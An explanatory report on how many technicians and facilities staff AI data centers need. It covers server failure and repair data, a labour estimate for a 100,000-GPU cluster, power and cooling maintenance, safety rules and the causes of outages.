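# Technician Staffing and Hands-On Labor in AI Data Centers

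## What an AI data center is and who works in one

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of computers that train and run AI models. Software handles most of the computers' moment-to-moment operation. People on site install the machines, replace broken parts, look after the power and cooling equipment, and control who comes in. The staff is small for the size of the buildings. A large site may take thousands of workers to build and then keep only dozens or hundreds, as Rumage reported in *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job* (2026).

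### From the chip to the campus

The basic component of an AI data center is the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that performs many calculations at once. A typical AI server is a computer with eight GPUs, plus ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies. Servers slide into a rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall that also holds power equipment and switches, the devices that pass data between machines. At Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in 2024, each rack holds eight of these servers, or 64 GPUs, according to NADDOD, a seller of network parts. Nvidia's newer NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts that rack's power draw at more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times that of a rack in a data center that does no AI work.

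A cluster is a set of servers that share a fast network to work on one task. A campus is several data center buildings on one site. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, counts buildings as one data center if they are within about 10 km of each other and share an operator or a hardware owner. A hyperscale data center is a very large one, usually tens of megawatts or more, used for one company's cloud or AI computing.

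Data center size is usually measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts, because floor space costs far less than the electrical and cooling equipment behind it. Operators also price their space by the kilowatt, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. A site's size may be given as IT power, which is what the computers alone can draw, or as total site power, which includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* assumes that total power is 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power unless there is better evidence for a site. A campus in Abilene, Texas, can therefore be listed as either 824 MW or 1.2 gigawatts (1,200 MW).

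Electricity comes from the public grid, an on-site power plant, or both. A substation lowers the voltage, switchgear (large circuit breakers) routes the current or cuts it off, and distribution units feed the racks. In an outage, uninterruptible power supplies, usually banks of batteries, carry the load while the backup generators start. Keith Fong, a team lead at a data center in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the lights may go out for a split second when the power fails, but the servers keep running (*Data centre ‘building doctor’*, 2026).

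Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. In a modern AI rack, liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips, leaves the rack and passes its heat to a separate loop of water. The water carries the heat to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine, which releases it outdoors. Some chillers blow outside air over their coils, and others send warm water to a tower where part of it evaporates. Each stage has pumps, valves or fans that wear out.

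### Why one broken server can stall thousands

Training a large model is synchronous. Thousands of GPUs each process a share of the data or the model, then exchange results before starting the next step, so a GPU that drops out holds up all the others. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes how this affects a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Current methods split each layer of the model across the eight GPUs in a server. If a single GPU, network card or optical transceiver (the plug-in part that turns electrical signals into light) fails, the whole server drops out of the training run.

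Failures are frequent because there are so many parts. If network links last five years on average, the first failure among 100,000 of them comes after about 26 minutes. The simplest way to recover is to return to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. If the system saves every 100 steps and each step takes two seconds, a failure just before a save loses a little over three minutes of work on every GPU, or 229 GPU-days in total. A faster method copies the state from the memory of other GPUs and loses about four GPU-days.

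The job also needs a working server to replace the broken one, so operators keep spares switched on. Many faults disappear after a restart. For the others, a technician has to find and replace the bad part, which keeps the server out of service for at least several hours and often for days. If there were too few technicians, a training run would therefore continue until the spares ran out, and then stall or have to shrink. Patel and Nishball also warned that a single fault could take down all 72 GPUs of an NVL72 rack, which would use up spares much faster.

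### Who owns what at Abilene

The people in a data center often work for different companies. An operator runs the building, including its power and cooling, and tenants pay to use it. *What's It Like Inside a Data Center?* (Marx, 2026) describes both common arrangements at Digital Realty, a large operator. The company leases entire buildings to single companies and also rents rack space to many customers, which is called colocation. Fong's employer in Singapore is also a colocation company, and the computers in its halls belong to its customers. His team will inspect or troubleshoot a machine for a customer who cannot come in person, a service known in the trade as remote hands.

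The Abilene campus is the flagship of Stargate, a $500 billion program to build data centers for OpenAI, and more companies are involved in owning and running it. Lancium, an energy infrastructure firm, owns the land. According to Futuriom's *Crusoe* (2025), the data center developer Crusoe constructed the buildings with money from a $15 billion joint venture with two investment firms. OpenAI leases from Oracle, not Crusoe. Crusoe also operates the campus, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

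Hiring is divided the same way. Oracle advertises for people to repair the servers, and Crusoe for people to run the gas turbines next door. Counting only one company's staff would miss much of the labor that keeps OpenAI's models running.

### The jobs on site

Hardware technicians install, test and replace servers, chips, cables and switches. Oracle's advertisement for the job at Abilene, posted on UNC Charlotte's careers site as *Data Center Technician 2*, describes typical work. Technicians mount equipment in racks, run and label copper and fiber cables, switch on new servers and hand them to the teams that load the software. They repair hardware within agreed times and write a report for the next shift. They also receive, track and ship equipment, including the spare parts that repairs depend on. Applicants must be able to lift 50 pounds, climb a nine-foot ladder and work shifts of 10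 to 12 hours, including nights and holidays.

Facilities technicians operate and maintain the electrical and cooling plant. Employers often call them engineers, though most of the work is inspection, maintenance and emergency response, and little of it is design. Crusoe's *Lead Facilities Engineer, Data Center* covers generators, switchgear, battery systems, cooling, plumbing and fire protection, and supervising outside contractors. Fong walks more than 10,000 steps on a typical day across six floors, checking sensors and watching for unusually hot spots or a burning smell. Abilene also has a power station, and Crusoe's *Operations & Maintenance Technician I* (2026) describes a job there reading gauges, testing water chemistry, opening and closing breakers, and repairing pumps and valves on rotating 12-hour shifts.

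Fong's site has guards, a fence with intrusion sensors, and mantraps, which are small lobbies whose second door opens only after the first has closed. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported that Oracle sought its own physical security manager for Abilene, along with a senior manager of operations and three site leads. Such managers schedule staff, hire vendors, manage the budget and are responsible for safety rules.

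Installation crews come in waves, with each new hall or generation of chips. Oracle's list for Abilene included "build delivery" engineers and a commissioning engineer, who tests new systems before they go into use. Some installation work is very precise. A Chinese-language article, Wallstreetcn's *年薪6.6万美元起，我在数据中心当“AI保姆”*, describes a contractor's technician who joins optical fibers with cores 8 to 9 micrometers wide, aligning them at 1,000-fold magnification and fusing the glass with an electric arc. One room of a hyperscale site may contain thousands of these joints. The article also reports that of up to 120 people present at a Digital Realty site in Virginia, about 50 are employees, and the others include contract guards and customers' staff.

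Construction workers are a separate group, and a far larger one during construction. Oracle (2025) counted more than 6,400 of them a day at Abilene, apart from the ongoing jobs. Both groups can be on site together for a long time. Abilene's first building was running by late September 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running only around the start of November 2026. For more than a year, technicians repaired servers in some buildings while builders finished others, so a headcount of the whole site would have included both groups.

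Remote engineers are essential to the service but rarely in the building. They watch the software, restart servers and move jobs between machines from an office. Sometimes they can't fix a problem remotely. During Facebook's large outage in 2021, the company had to send engineers to its data centers to reach the affected equipment, and the buildings' access controls slowed them down, according to Data Center Knowledge.

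### The reference cluster

This report estimates labor for a reference cluster of 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 eight-GPU servers, with an IT power of about 150 MW. At 64 GPUs per rack, the servers fill roughly 1,560 racks.

The power figure comes from Patel and Nishball. An H100 draws 700 watts, and the other parts of its server add about 575 watts per GPU. That makes 127.5 MW for 100,000 GPUs. Storage, network switches and other machines add around 10 percent, for a total of 140 MW, which Patel and Nishball round up to 150 MW. With cooling and other overhead, the whole site would need about 180 to 210 MW. Their estimate of yearly consumption, 1.59 terawatt-hours, is an average of 181 MW, near the low end of that range.

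Colossus 1 reached this size in September 2024 and was then the largest AI data center. Epoch AI finds that the record size has doubled every seven months since. The figures below compare the largest sites of late 2026 with the reference cluster. Computing power is in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's chips.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Computing power (H100-equivalents) |
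|---|---|---|
| Reference cluster | 150 | 100,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |

The figures for the three real sites are Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure, and it estimated Colossus 2 at only 946 MW in early November.

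Newer chips also use more power each. A building at Abilene has 103 MW of IT power for about 50,000 GPUs, or roughly 2 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would fill two buildings and need 206 MW. Scaling labor from the reference cluster by megawatts alone would therefore be misleading, because server repairs depend mostly on the number of parts that can fail, and facilities work depends mostly on the amount of electrical and cooling equipment.

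### What "how many people" leaves out

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time, taken here as 1,800 hours on the job a year after leave, sickness and training. Oracle's terms at Abilene come close to that. A 40-hour week adds up to 2,080 hours a year. Subtracting 13 days of vacation, 11 holidays and 72 hours of sick leave leaves 1,816, and two days of training account for the other 16. A year has 8,760 hours, so one FTE covers about a fifth of it.

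Unattended operation means that a data center runs for a stated length of time, at a stated share of full capacity, with nobody on site or visiting. Engineers may still work on the software remotely. The definition includes the time and share because almost any data center would otherwise qualify, even if it could run unattended for only an hour.

As a hypothetical example, suppose ten of the reference cluster's 12,500 servers break each day and restarting doesn't fix them. Without repairs, about 300 servers (2.4 percent) would be out of service after a month, and about a quarter of the cluster after a year. An owner who can accept losing 1 percent of the servers would need a technician within two weeks, while one who can accept losing 5 percent could wait about nine weeks.

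Over longer periods, technicians have to repair an average of ten servers a day to keep the backlog from growing, but the site can choose how long each server waits. The number of servers out of service at any moment is the number that fail per day times the days each one is out. With ten failures a day, that is 20 servers if a repair takes two days and 300 if it takes thirty. A site that accepts the longer wait can do without a night shift and perhaps have its technicians visit once a week. A staffing estimate therefore has to specify how many servers must stay running and for how long, as in "so many FTEs to keep 95 percent of the servers running for a year."

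This arithmetic applies poorly to power and cooling. Some of the work can wait. Fong's team did no maintenance on November 11, a big online shopping day, to avoid disturbing its customers' systems. But while a broken server takes eight GPUs offline, a cooling fault can shut down a whole hall within minutes if the backup fails too. An unstaffed site might lose servers one by one for months, but a power or cooling failure could also take out thousands of them on the second day.

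## How failed servers and cables get repaired

Most steps in a server repair happen without anyone touching the machine. Software detects the fault, takes the server out of service, tests it and picks a part to work on. A technician then unplugs or replaces that part, and the tests run again. The physical work takes fairly few hours in total, but some servers can't return to service without it.

### One failure, step by step

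If two of the eight GPUs in a server stop responding during a training run, the job crashes and the cluster's software restarts it on a spare server. This is usually quick. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 GPUs over 21.9 days, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a median of 9.7 minutes from an interruption to the next training step. The original server is still broken when training resumes.

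Repairs start with remedies that don't need a visit from a technician. At Reflection, every GPU machine runs health checks in the background, and a failed check stops new jobs from going to that machine. Depending on the fault, the next step is a reboot, a power cycle (switching the electricity off and on again) or a handoff to the vendor. According to *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), staff at the Delta supercomputer reset whole servers instead of single GPUs, which can take up to 48 hours, including time for other jobs on the server to finish.

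If the fault persists, the server needs longer tests. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing suite at Google that runs workloads and stress tests on the machine for many hours. It produces a pass or a fail, along with temperatures, data speeds and error messages. A fail doesn't show where to start the repair, because each machine has more than 100 field-replaceable units. These are parts that a technician can replace on site, including GPUs, memory modules, fans, power supplies and cables.

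Diagnostic software uses the test data to identify the part most likely to have failed. If a server doesn't detect two of its GPUs, and both connect to the processors through the same chain of cables and adapters, that chain is probably at fault. If they use separate chains, the fault is more likely to be in the GPUs themselves or the board that holds them.

A technician then has to go to the rack, and often starts by reseating the part, which means unplugging it and plugging it back in. This fixes many failures. If it doesn't work, the technician replaces the part. Google's plan for a suspected processor fault, for example, is to reseat the processor, then swap it, then swap the motherboard. The full tests run again after each attempt, so a wrong guess adds many hours of testing and another wait for a technician. Reflection also puts every repaired machine through an acceptance test of 2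 to 2.5 hours before it can take jobs again.

Technicians are needed on site only to reseat or swap the part and to run related errands, such as fetching the spare and sending back the faulty part. Remote engineers and software can handle the rest. Most of the delay comes from waiting. Wen and colleagues note that the speed of their diagnostic software hardly matters, because the tests take many hours and the waits for technicians are even longer.

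### Google's trial of automated diagnosis

Engineers and technicians at Google used to decide what to repair. As the number of machines grew, the company replaced their judgment with rules, eventually many hundreds of them. Each symptom added points to one or more possible part faults, and the system prescribed a repair for the fault with the most points. The rules needed constant upkeep, and every new type of machine needed new ones.

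HardwareDx replaces the rules with a neural network. It represents each machine as a graph, with parts as points and physical connections as lines, and attaches test results and error messages to the parts they came from. The network estimates the probability that each part is faulty, and any part above 50 percent gets the next action in its repair plan. The graph is important. Two simpler models without it scored about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.99 for the full system.

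Google tested HardwareDx by randomly assigning live machines to either the new system or the old rules. HardwareDx handled half of the H100 machines in a pilot and 20 percent of the machines with TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The analysis covers 225 repair windows on H100 machines and 2,567 on TPU machines.

| Result | H100 | TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in mean time to repair | 18.3% (± 7.6) | 16.1% (± 2.6) |
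| Reduction in repair time that delays new clusters | 28.3% (± 10.7) | 25.1% (± 2.5) |
| Cases diagnosed automatically, old rules | 83.1% | 72.9% |
| Cases diagnosed automatically, HardwareDx | 93.9% | 82.8% |

Time to repair here means the time a machine spends in the loop of testing, diagnosis and repair before it returns to service. The second row covers the slower repairs that delay the handover of a new cluster, since a contract requires a certain share of its machines to be working before handover. The ± figures are one standard error. The H100 result is quite uncertain, with a 95 percent range of about 3 to 33 percent, while the TPU range is much narrower, at about 11 to 21 percent.

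The trial measured machine downtime, not technicians' hours, although better guesses should save some visits. A separate test on 941 past repairs gives a rough idea of how many visits. A variant of HardwareDx recommended the actions that preceded the final passing test in 63 percent of those repairs, compared with 56 percent for the existing system. When they succeeded, the variant would have saved an average of 0.50 rounds of repair and the existing system 0.29. The sample was deliberately harder than normal, so the typical saving is probably a small fraction of a visit.

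### What experts still do

HardwareDx leaves about 6 percent of H100 cases and 17 percent of TPU cases without an automatic diagnosis, down from 17 and 27 percent under the old rules. If a machine keeps failing after a set number of rounds, expert technicians diagnose it by hand. Experts also label past cases so the system can learn from them. They read a machine's full repair history and decide which parts needed work.

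Faults that occur together are especially hard to diagnose. At Google, for example, some machines had both memory errors and slow data connections. The old rules called for repairing both, even though faulty memory modules were causing the slow connections. HardwareDx learned to start with the memory.

New hardware brings back some of the manual work. When Nvidia's H200 became generally available, HardwareDx diagnosed 72 percent of the test cases correctly, compared with 60 percent for the rules. Four months later, HardwareDx had reached 94 percent. An operator that buys each new generation of chips early will go through this period each time.

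Some faults produce no error message. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes 37 interruptions at Meta from numerical errors, including silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong results without reporting a fault. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, in investigations that took several hours to several days. Machines that merely run slowly are also easy to miss. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a 63-server cluster where operators found the slow ones only by comparing training speeds between sessions. Engineers can do much of this diagnosis from an office, so a shortage of experts is a different problem from a shortage of people on site.

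### Reseats, swaps and waiting at Meta

Meta has published unusually detailed repair data for one server part, the network card. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) compares a card Meta designed with a vendor's card on the same type of server over ten months. By the end of that period, Meta's card was in hundreds of thousands of servers. These are general-purpose servers, so the figures are only a rough guide to AI machines.

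| Repair data | Meta's card | Vendor's card |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to repair | 125.5 hours | 197.9 hours |
| Time within which 90% of repairs finish | 188 hours | 289 hours |
| Reseats that solved the problem | 63.2% | 38.8% |
| Swap rate | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| Accuracy of automated diagnosis | 49.2% | 31.4% |

A repair took an average of 125.5 hours, or more than five days, with Meta's card and more than eight days with the vendor's. The slowest tenth of repairs took at least eight days with Meta's card and at least 12 with the vendor's. But reseating a card is a short job. Even if a technician spent a generous 2.25 hours on each repair, that would be less than 2 percent of the average time for Meta's card. The rest is testing, diagnosis and waiting for a person or a part.

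Hiring more technicians shortens repairs only when servers are waiting for a technician. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips, identifies the outside servicing schedule as the main limit on repair time. Automation there cut the average time to return a machine to use from 55.5 hours to about 5, assuming a replacement is always available.

If every repair starts with a reseat and every failed reseat leads to exactly one more visit, repairs average 1.37 visits for Meta's card and 1.61 for the vendor's, based on the reseat data. The true number could be lower if engineers fix some cases remotely after a failed reseat, or higher if some second visits also fail.

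The cards themselves rarely failed. By the last months of the study, Meta's card needed 0.2 to 0.9 repairs per 1,000 servers per month, about the same as the vendor's. At that rate, 12,500 such servers would need 3 to 11 repairs a month. AI servers would need more repairs because each has more network cards.

These rates exclude two known problems that caused about 60 percent of all repairs to Meta's card. One was a bug in the software that starts a server over the network. It affected about 3 percent of the cards deployed at the time and generated hundreds of repair tickets. Engineers took three weeks to find the cause. Healthy servers that shared a tray with the failed ones also had to stay out of production.

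### Which parts fail in AI clusters

GPUs and their memory cause many of the interruptions in AI clusters. Salpekar and colleagues classified 678 interruptions of a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta and found that hardware caused about 78 percent. The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 23 percent of all interruptions, and devices on the server's internal data connections (PCIe) caused 18 percent. Faulty GPU computation caused 7 percent, network switches and cables 5 percent, and solid-state drives 4 percent. Cooling caused only two interruptions.

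Smaller clusters show a similar mix of faults, with more in the connections. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports 21 faults in three months on a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s. Nine were in GPUs, five in the switches between servers, four in the links and switches inside servers, and one in a network card's transceiver. At Lablup's cluster of 504 newer B200 GPUs, five of the 17 failures were in NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, making it the most common type.

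Cables may fail less often than some estimates imply. In Patel and Nishball's example, links last an average of five years, so about 55 of every 100,000 would fail each day. Borrill's *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from Alibaba showing that 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month. At that rate, about two of every 100,000 links would fail each day.

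Estimates of the total failure rate differ widely. Wen and colleagues cite one failure every 15 to 18 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, or 80 to 96 a day. The 18-minute figure is a projection by Salpekar and colleagues for synchronous training at that scale. The table scales measured rates to the reference cluster in proportion to the number of GPUs or servers.

| Cluster | Measured rate | Equivalent for 100,000 GPUs |
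|---|---|---|
| Reflection, 6,144 GPUs | 103 recoveries in 20.2 days of running | 83 a day |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 17 failures in 55 days | 61 a day |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 29 a day |
| SAKURAONE, 800 GPUs | 21 faults in 90 days | 29 a day |

For comparison, Meta's older Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. The same rate per GPU would mean 47 a day at this scale.

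The figures differ partly because the sources count different things. Reflection's figure includes software crashes and expired login credentials, so it overstates the number of broken machines. The age of the hardware also matters. SAKURAONE had 13 of its 21 faults in January 2025, its first month of full-scale operation, and three in March. In its first month, a new cluster could need about twice as many repairs as its three-month average.

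### How many failures need a visit

The share of failures that restarting training solves varies a lot between clusters. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies of how often training could resume on the same hardware without a reset, repair or replacement. It could do so after only 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and after 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. The remaining 77 and 27 percent are upper limits on the share of failures that needed hands-on work, because an engineer can reset a GPU or reboot a server remotely.

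Of the seven GPU error codes seen on Lablup's cluster, some correct themselves, and for the rest Lablup recommends restarting the job, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. A technician is needed only if the fault returns.

SAKURAONE offers the most direct evidence. Restarting the server fixed 10 of the 21 faults. Three needed new parts from the vendor, which took days to weeks to arrive: a GPU tray, an NVLink module and a transceiver. Konishi and colleagues don't say how the other eight were fixed, so the share needing hands-on repair was between 14 percent (3 of 21) and 52 percent (11 of 21). With so few cases, chance alone could put the true replacement rate anywhere from about 3 to 36 percent.

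*AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) simulates a cluster in which automated repair handles 80 percent of cases, taking two hours on average, and people handle the other 20 percent, taking two days on average. The values are illustrative and do not come from Meta's data, although two of the researchers work there.

The length of a repair visit is harder to establish. The repair times from Google and Meta measure how long a server is out of service, which is a poor guide to how long a technician works on it. An estimate of 1.5 hours per visit, including time for walking, paperwork and fetching the part, is therefore an assumption.

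Liquid-cooled racks could make visits longer, because a technician who removes a tray also has to disconnect the coolant and check for leaks afterward. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each and nine switch trays, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). Removing one compute tray takes four GPUs offline, half as many as removing an ordinary AI server. But every GPU connects to every switch chip in the rack, so a faulty switch tray affects all 72 GPUs. Reflection traced most of its NVLink faults to these switches.

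### The workload for 100,000 GPUs

The number of full-time staff needed for repairs, at 1,800 hours a year each, is:

staff = failures per year × share needing hands × visits per repair × hours per visit ÷ 1,800

One failure every 15 to 18 minutes is about 87 a day, or 31,755 a year. If half of them need hands-on work, and each of those takes an average of 1.5 visits of 1.5 hours, the work comes to about 35,700 hours a year. That is about 20 FTE, or 0.13 FTE per MW of the reference cluster's 150 MW of IT power.

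The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as they are.

| Input | Starting value | Changed to | Result (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per day | 87 | 29 (Meta and SAKURAONE) | 7 |
| | | 96 (one every 15 minutes) | 22 |
| Share needing hands | 50% | 14% (parts replaced at SAKURAONE) | 6 |
| | | 77% (upper limit from ByteDance) | 31 |
| Visits per repair | 1.5 | 1.37 (Meta's network card) | 18 |
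| | | 1.61 (vendor's network card) | 21 |
| Hours per visit | 1.5 | 0.5 (assumed) | 7 |
| | | 3 (assumed) | 40 |

The estimate of technician work changes little with the number of visits within the measured range, but each of the other three inputs can change it by a factor of three or more. The failure rate and the share of failures that need a technician have to use the same definition of failure. Few software crashes need a technician, so combining a failure count that includes them with a share measured on hardware faults overestimates the work.

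SAKURAONE is the only one of these clusters with both figures. It has 29 faults a day. If 14 to 52 percent of them need hands-on repair, technicians would have 4 to 15 servers to repair each day. At 1.37 to 1.61 visits per server and 1.5 hours per visit, that work would take about 2 to 7 FTE, or 0.01 to 0.05 FTE per MW.

IBM's failure rates lead to a similar estimate. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many failures needing vendor repair. If those percentages refer to servers, a cluster of 12,500 would have 8 to 21 failures a day. Even if every failure needed a technician, the work would take 4 to 9 FTE, again assuming 1.5 visits of 1.5 hours each. Cable failures at Alibaba's rate would add less than one FTE.

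Twenty FTE is therefore a cautious estimate, and 2 to 9 fits the measured rates better. The lower range comes from one small cluster and one secondhand figure, and both estimates depend on the assumed 1.5 hours. A job that takes two people counts twice. The formula also leaves out installing new servers, planned upgrades, and the hours technicians spend on duty with nothing to repair.

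## How people keep the power and cooling running

Repairs to a broken server can wait days, but a stopped coolant pump can shut down a rack in less than a minute, so engineers have automated the first response to most power and cooling faults. People maintain the equipment so that the automatic response works, and they take over when it fails.

### From the grid to the rack

Protective relays measure the current through the site's transformers and switchgear. If they detect a short circuit, they open a breaker in a fraction of a second. Operators can open and close many breakers from a control room, but someone has to find and repair the fault before the breaker can safely close again.

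If the grid fails, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carries the load while a controller starts the generators and a transfer switch connects them to the building. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023) puts the wait for the generators at up to a minute. Nobody has to do anything unless a step fails, in which case someone may have to start a generator by hand or route power around a broken UPS.

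Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), in the US, traced a loss of cooling to a blown inverter, the part of a UPS that turns battery power into alternating current. The fault stopped every chiller and water pump. Staff began shutting down computers to reduce the heat, moved the affected equipment to a bypass line and restarted the cooling. The bypass came straight from the grid, so any dip in grid power could have taken the computers down again.

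Most operators also install spare power equipment, so technicians can repair one unit while the others carry the load. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 percent of operators most commonly have two complete sets of power equipment (2N), and another 40 percent have one unit more than they need (N+1). Only 16 percent would let a trained AI system reconfigure electrical and mechanical equipment, though 71 percent would let one analyze sensor data and alarms.

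### From the chip to the outside air

A coolant distribution unit (CDU) pumps coolant through the racks and transfers the heat the coolant absorbs to the building's water loop. *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System* (Schulz and Ye, 2026) notes that the data center operator, the server maker and the customer have to agree on temperature, pressure and flow.

Controllers adjust the pumps and valves. If a pump fails, a spare usually takes over automatically, according to Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026). A leak may trigger an automatic shutdown, depending on its size and position. People replace failed pumps, clean clogged filters, find leaks and restart chillers that have locked out. A leak inside a server is especially disruptive because repairing it will probably require shutting down every computer on the same coolant loop.

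It isn't always clear whose staff should do this work. With air cooling, the facilities team delivers cold air to the front of the rack, and the IT team looks after everything inside. Liquid coolant crosses that boundary, and Davis and Bizo found no industry consensus on who should maintain the CDUs, hoses and valves. Server vendors often supply their own CDUs. At Abilene, the boundary also separates two companies, Crusoe and Oracle.

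Some newer designs need less attention. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes the company's Rubin servers, which have no fans and accept coolant at up to 45°C. Outdoor air can cool water that warm in most climates, so a site may need fewer chillers. *nVent Google Project Deschutes 5.0 CDU* describes a coolant distribution unit whose filters a technician can isolate and service one at a time while coolant keeps flowing.

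### Routine maintenance

Several standards set or recommend intervals for electrical maintenance. NFPA 110 and NFPA 70B come from the US National Fire Protection Association, and IEEE 1188 comes from a professional body for electrical engineers. NFPA 110 is written for emergency power systems, such as those that supply lighting and alarms, but data centers can also use it as a benchmark for their other generators.

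| Equipment | Task | Interval | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | Inspect | Weekly | NFPA 110 |
| | Run under load for at least 30 minutes | Monthly | NFPA 110 |
| | Test fuel quality | Yearly | NFPA 110 |
| Transfer switches | Operate | Monthly | NFPA 110 |
| Sealed lead-acid batteries | Inspect | Monthly | IEEE 1188 |
| | Measure internal resistance | Quarterly | IEEE 1188 |
| | Test capacity by discharging | At least every two years | IEEE 1188 |
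| Switchgear and breakers | Scan for hot spots with an infrared camera | Yearly, or more often in poor condition | NFPA 70B |
| | Clean and test | Typically every one to five years, depending on condition | NFPA 70B |

Maintenance schedules for liquid cooling are less settled. A 2026 bulletin from ASHRAE, the main engineering society for heating and cooling, recommends laboratory tests to confirm that the coolant is evenly mixed after technicians fill a loop under vacuum. According to StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong*, the bulletin defers to the equipment makers' requirements. Later sampling intervals depend on the manufacturer. Technicians generally change filters when the pressure drop across them shows that they are clogging. Sensors monitor for leaks continuously, and staff look for drips and damp fittings on their rounds.

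Inspecting and running the generators takes little labor. With full diesel backup, the reference cluster's site would need about 70 generators of 3 MW each to supply 210 MW, without spares. If each weekly inspection takes a technician 15 minutes and each monthly run takes an hour, the total is 1,750 hours a year, or about one FTE. Batteries, breakers, pumps and chillers add more work, but a visiting crew could do much of the planned work.

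Refueling takes little labor unless a grid outage lasts a long time. Large diesel generators burn roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour. At the reference site's average of 181 MW, that is about 12,700 gallons an hour, so an 8,000-gallon tanker would have to arrive roughly every 40 minutes once the tanks ran low. People would have to receive and unload the trucks day and night.

### Work that needs a qualified person, or two

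US rules restrict who may do some of these jobs. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's rule 29 CFR 1910.333, employers must normally switch off live parts before anyone works on or near them. Only qualified people, meaning those with the relevant electrical training, may work on equipment that is still live. A qualified person must also test a circuit to confirm it is dead. Federal environmental rules require technicians who open a chiller's refrigerant circuit to be certified.

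A second rule, 29 CFR 1910.269, requires at least two workers for certain jobs that expose someone to parts at more than 600 volts, such as installing or repairing transformers. It covers power plants and distribution systems, including industrial installations equivalent to a utility's. One worker may do routine switching alone if the employer can show that it's safe, and may make some emergency repairs to protect the public. Equipment inside the halls usually runs below 600 volts, so the two-person requirement generally doesn't apply there, though employers may set stricter rules.

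If a tank, pit or other confined space is hazardous enough to require an entry permit, 29 CFR 1910.146 also requires an attendant outside for as long as anyone is in it. These rules set the number of people for a task, so a site need not have that many on every shift. It can schedule two electricians for planned work on a transformer, but after an unexpected failure the repair has to wait until both arrive.

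### Whether people prevent outages or cause them

In the 2026 survey by the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory and certification company, 56 percent of 85 respondents said power was the main cause of their latest impactful outage, up from 45 percent a year earlier. With so few respondents, the 95 percent range for the 2026 figure is about 45 to 67 percent, and chance could explain the increase. Donnellan and colleagues think the 2025 share was unusually low and the 2026 share may be a return to normal.

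Power-related outages mostly come from failures of backup equipment. In a separate Uptime survey of 129 respondents who had such outages, 39 percent named UPS failures among the most common causes, 34 percent named transfer switch failures and 28 percent named generator failures. Uptime doesn't count a grid failure as the cause of an outage, because on-site equipment should cover it.

In the main survey, 89 percent of respondents who had an impactful outage said that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. This seems to support the view that people cause outages. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) also reports that 92 percent of 220 respondents called human error at least a minor contributor to their significant outages. Of 199 respondents who chose the most common forms of error, 59 percent picked staff failing to follow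 procedures.

An outage at a CyrusOne data center near Chicago in November 2025 fits this view. It took down markets run by the exchange company CME for more than ten hours. CyrusOne told Bloomberg that on-site staff and contractors had failed to follow the procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather (*CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). The first repair attempts made the problem worse, according to a confidential report that Carrier Management (2025) describes. The technical problems began about 12 hours before the outage, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), so staff had time to respond.

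The design was also at fault, because the roughly 20-year-old site lacked automatic controls that could have overridden the mistake. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* classifies the outage as a mechanical single point of failure and says CyrusOne added backup cooling afterward.

The survey figures are weaker evidence against staff than they appear. "Management, processes or configuration" includes budgets, software settings and bad instructions as well as technicians' mistakes. Only about three in ten of the 220 respondents called human error a major contributor. The categories also overlap. If a generator fails to start because someone maintained it badly, Uptime usually counts it as a power failure, so the 56 percent and the 89 percent can include the same events.

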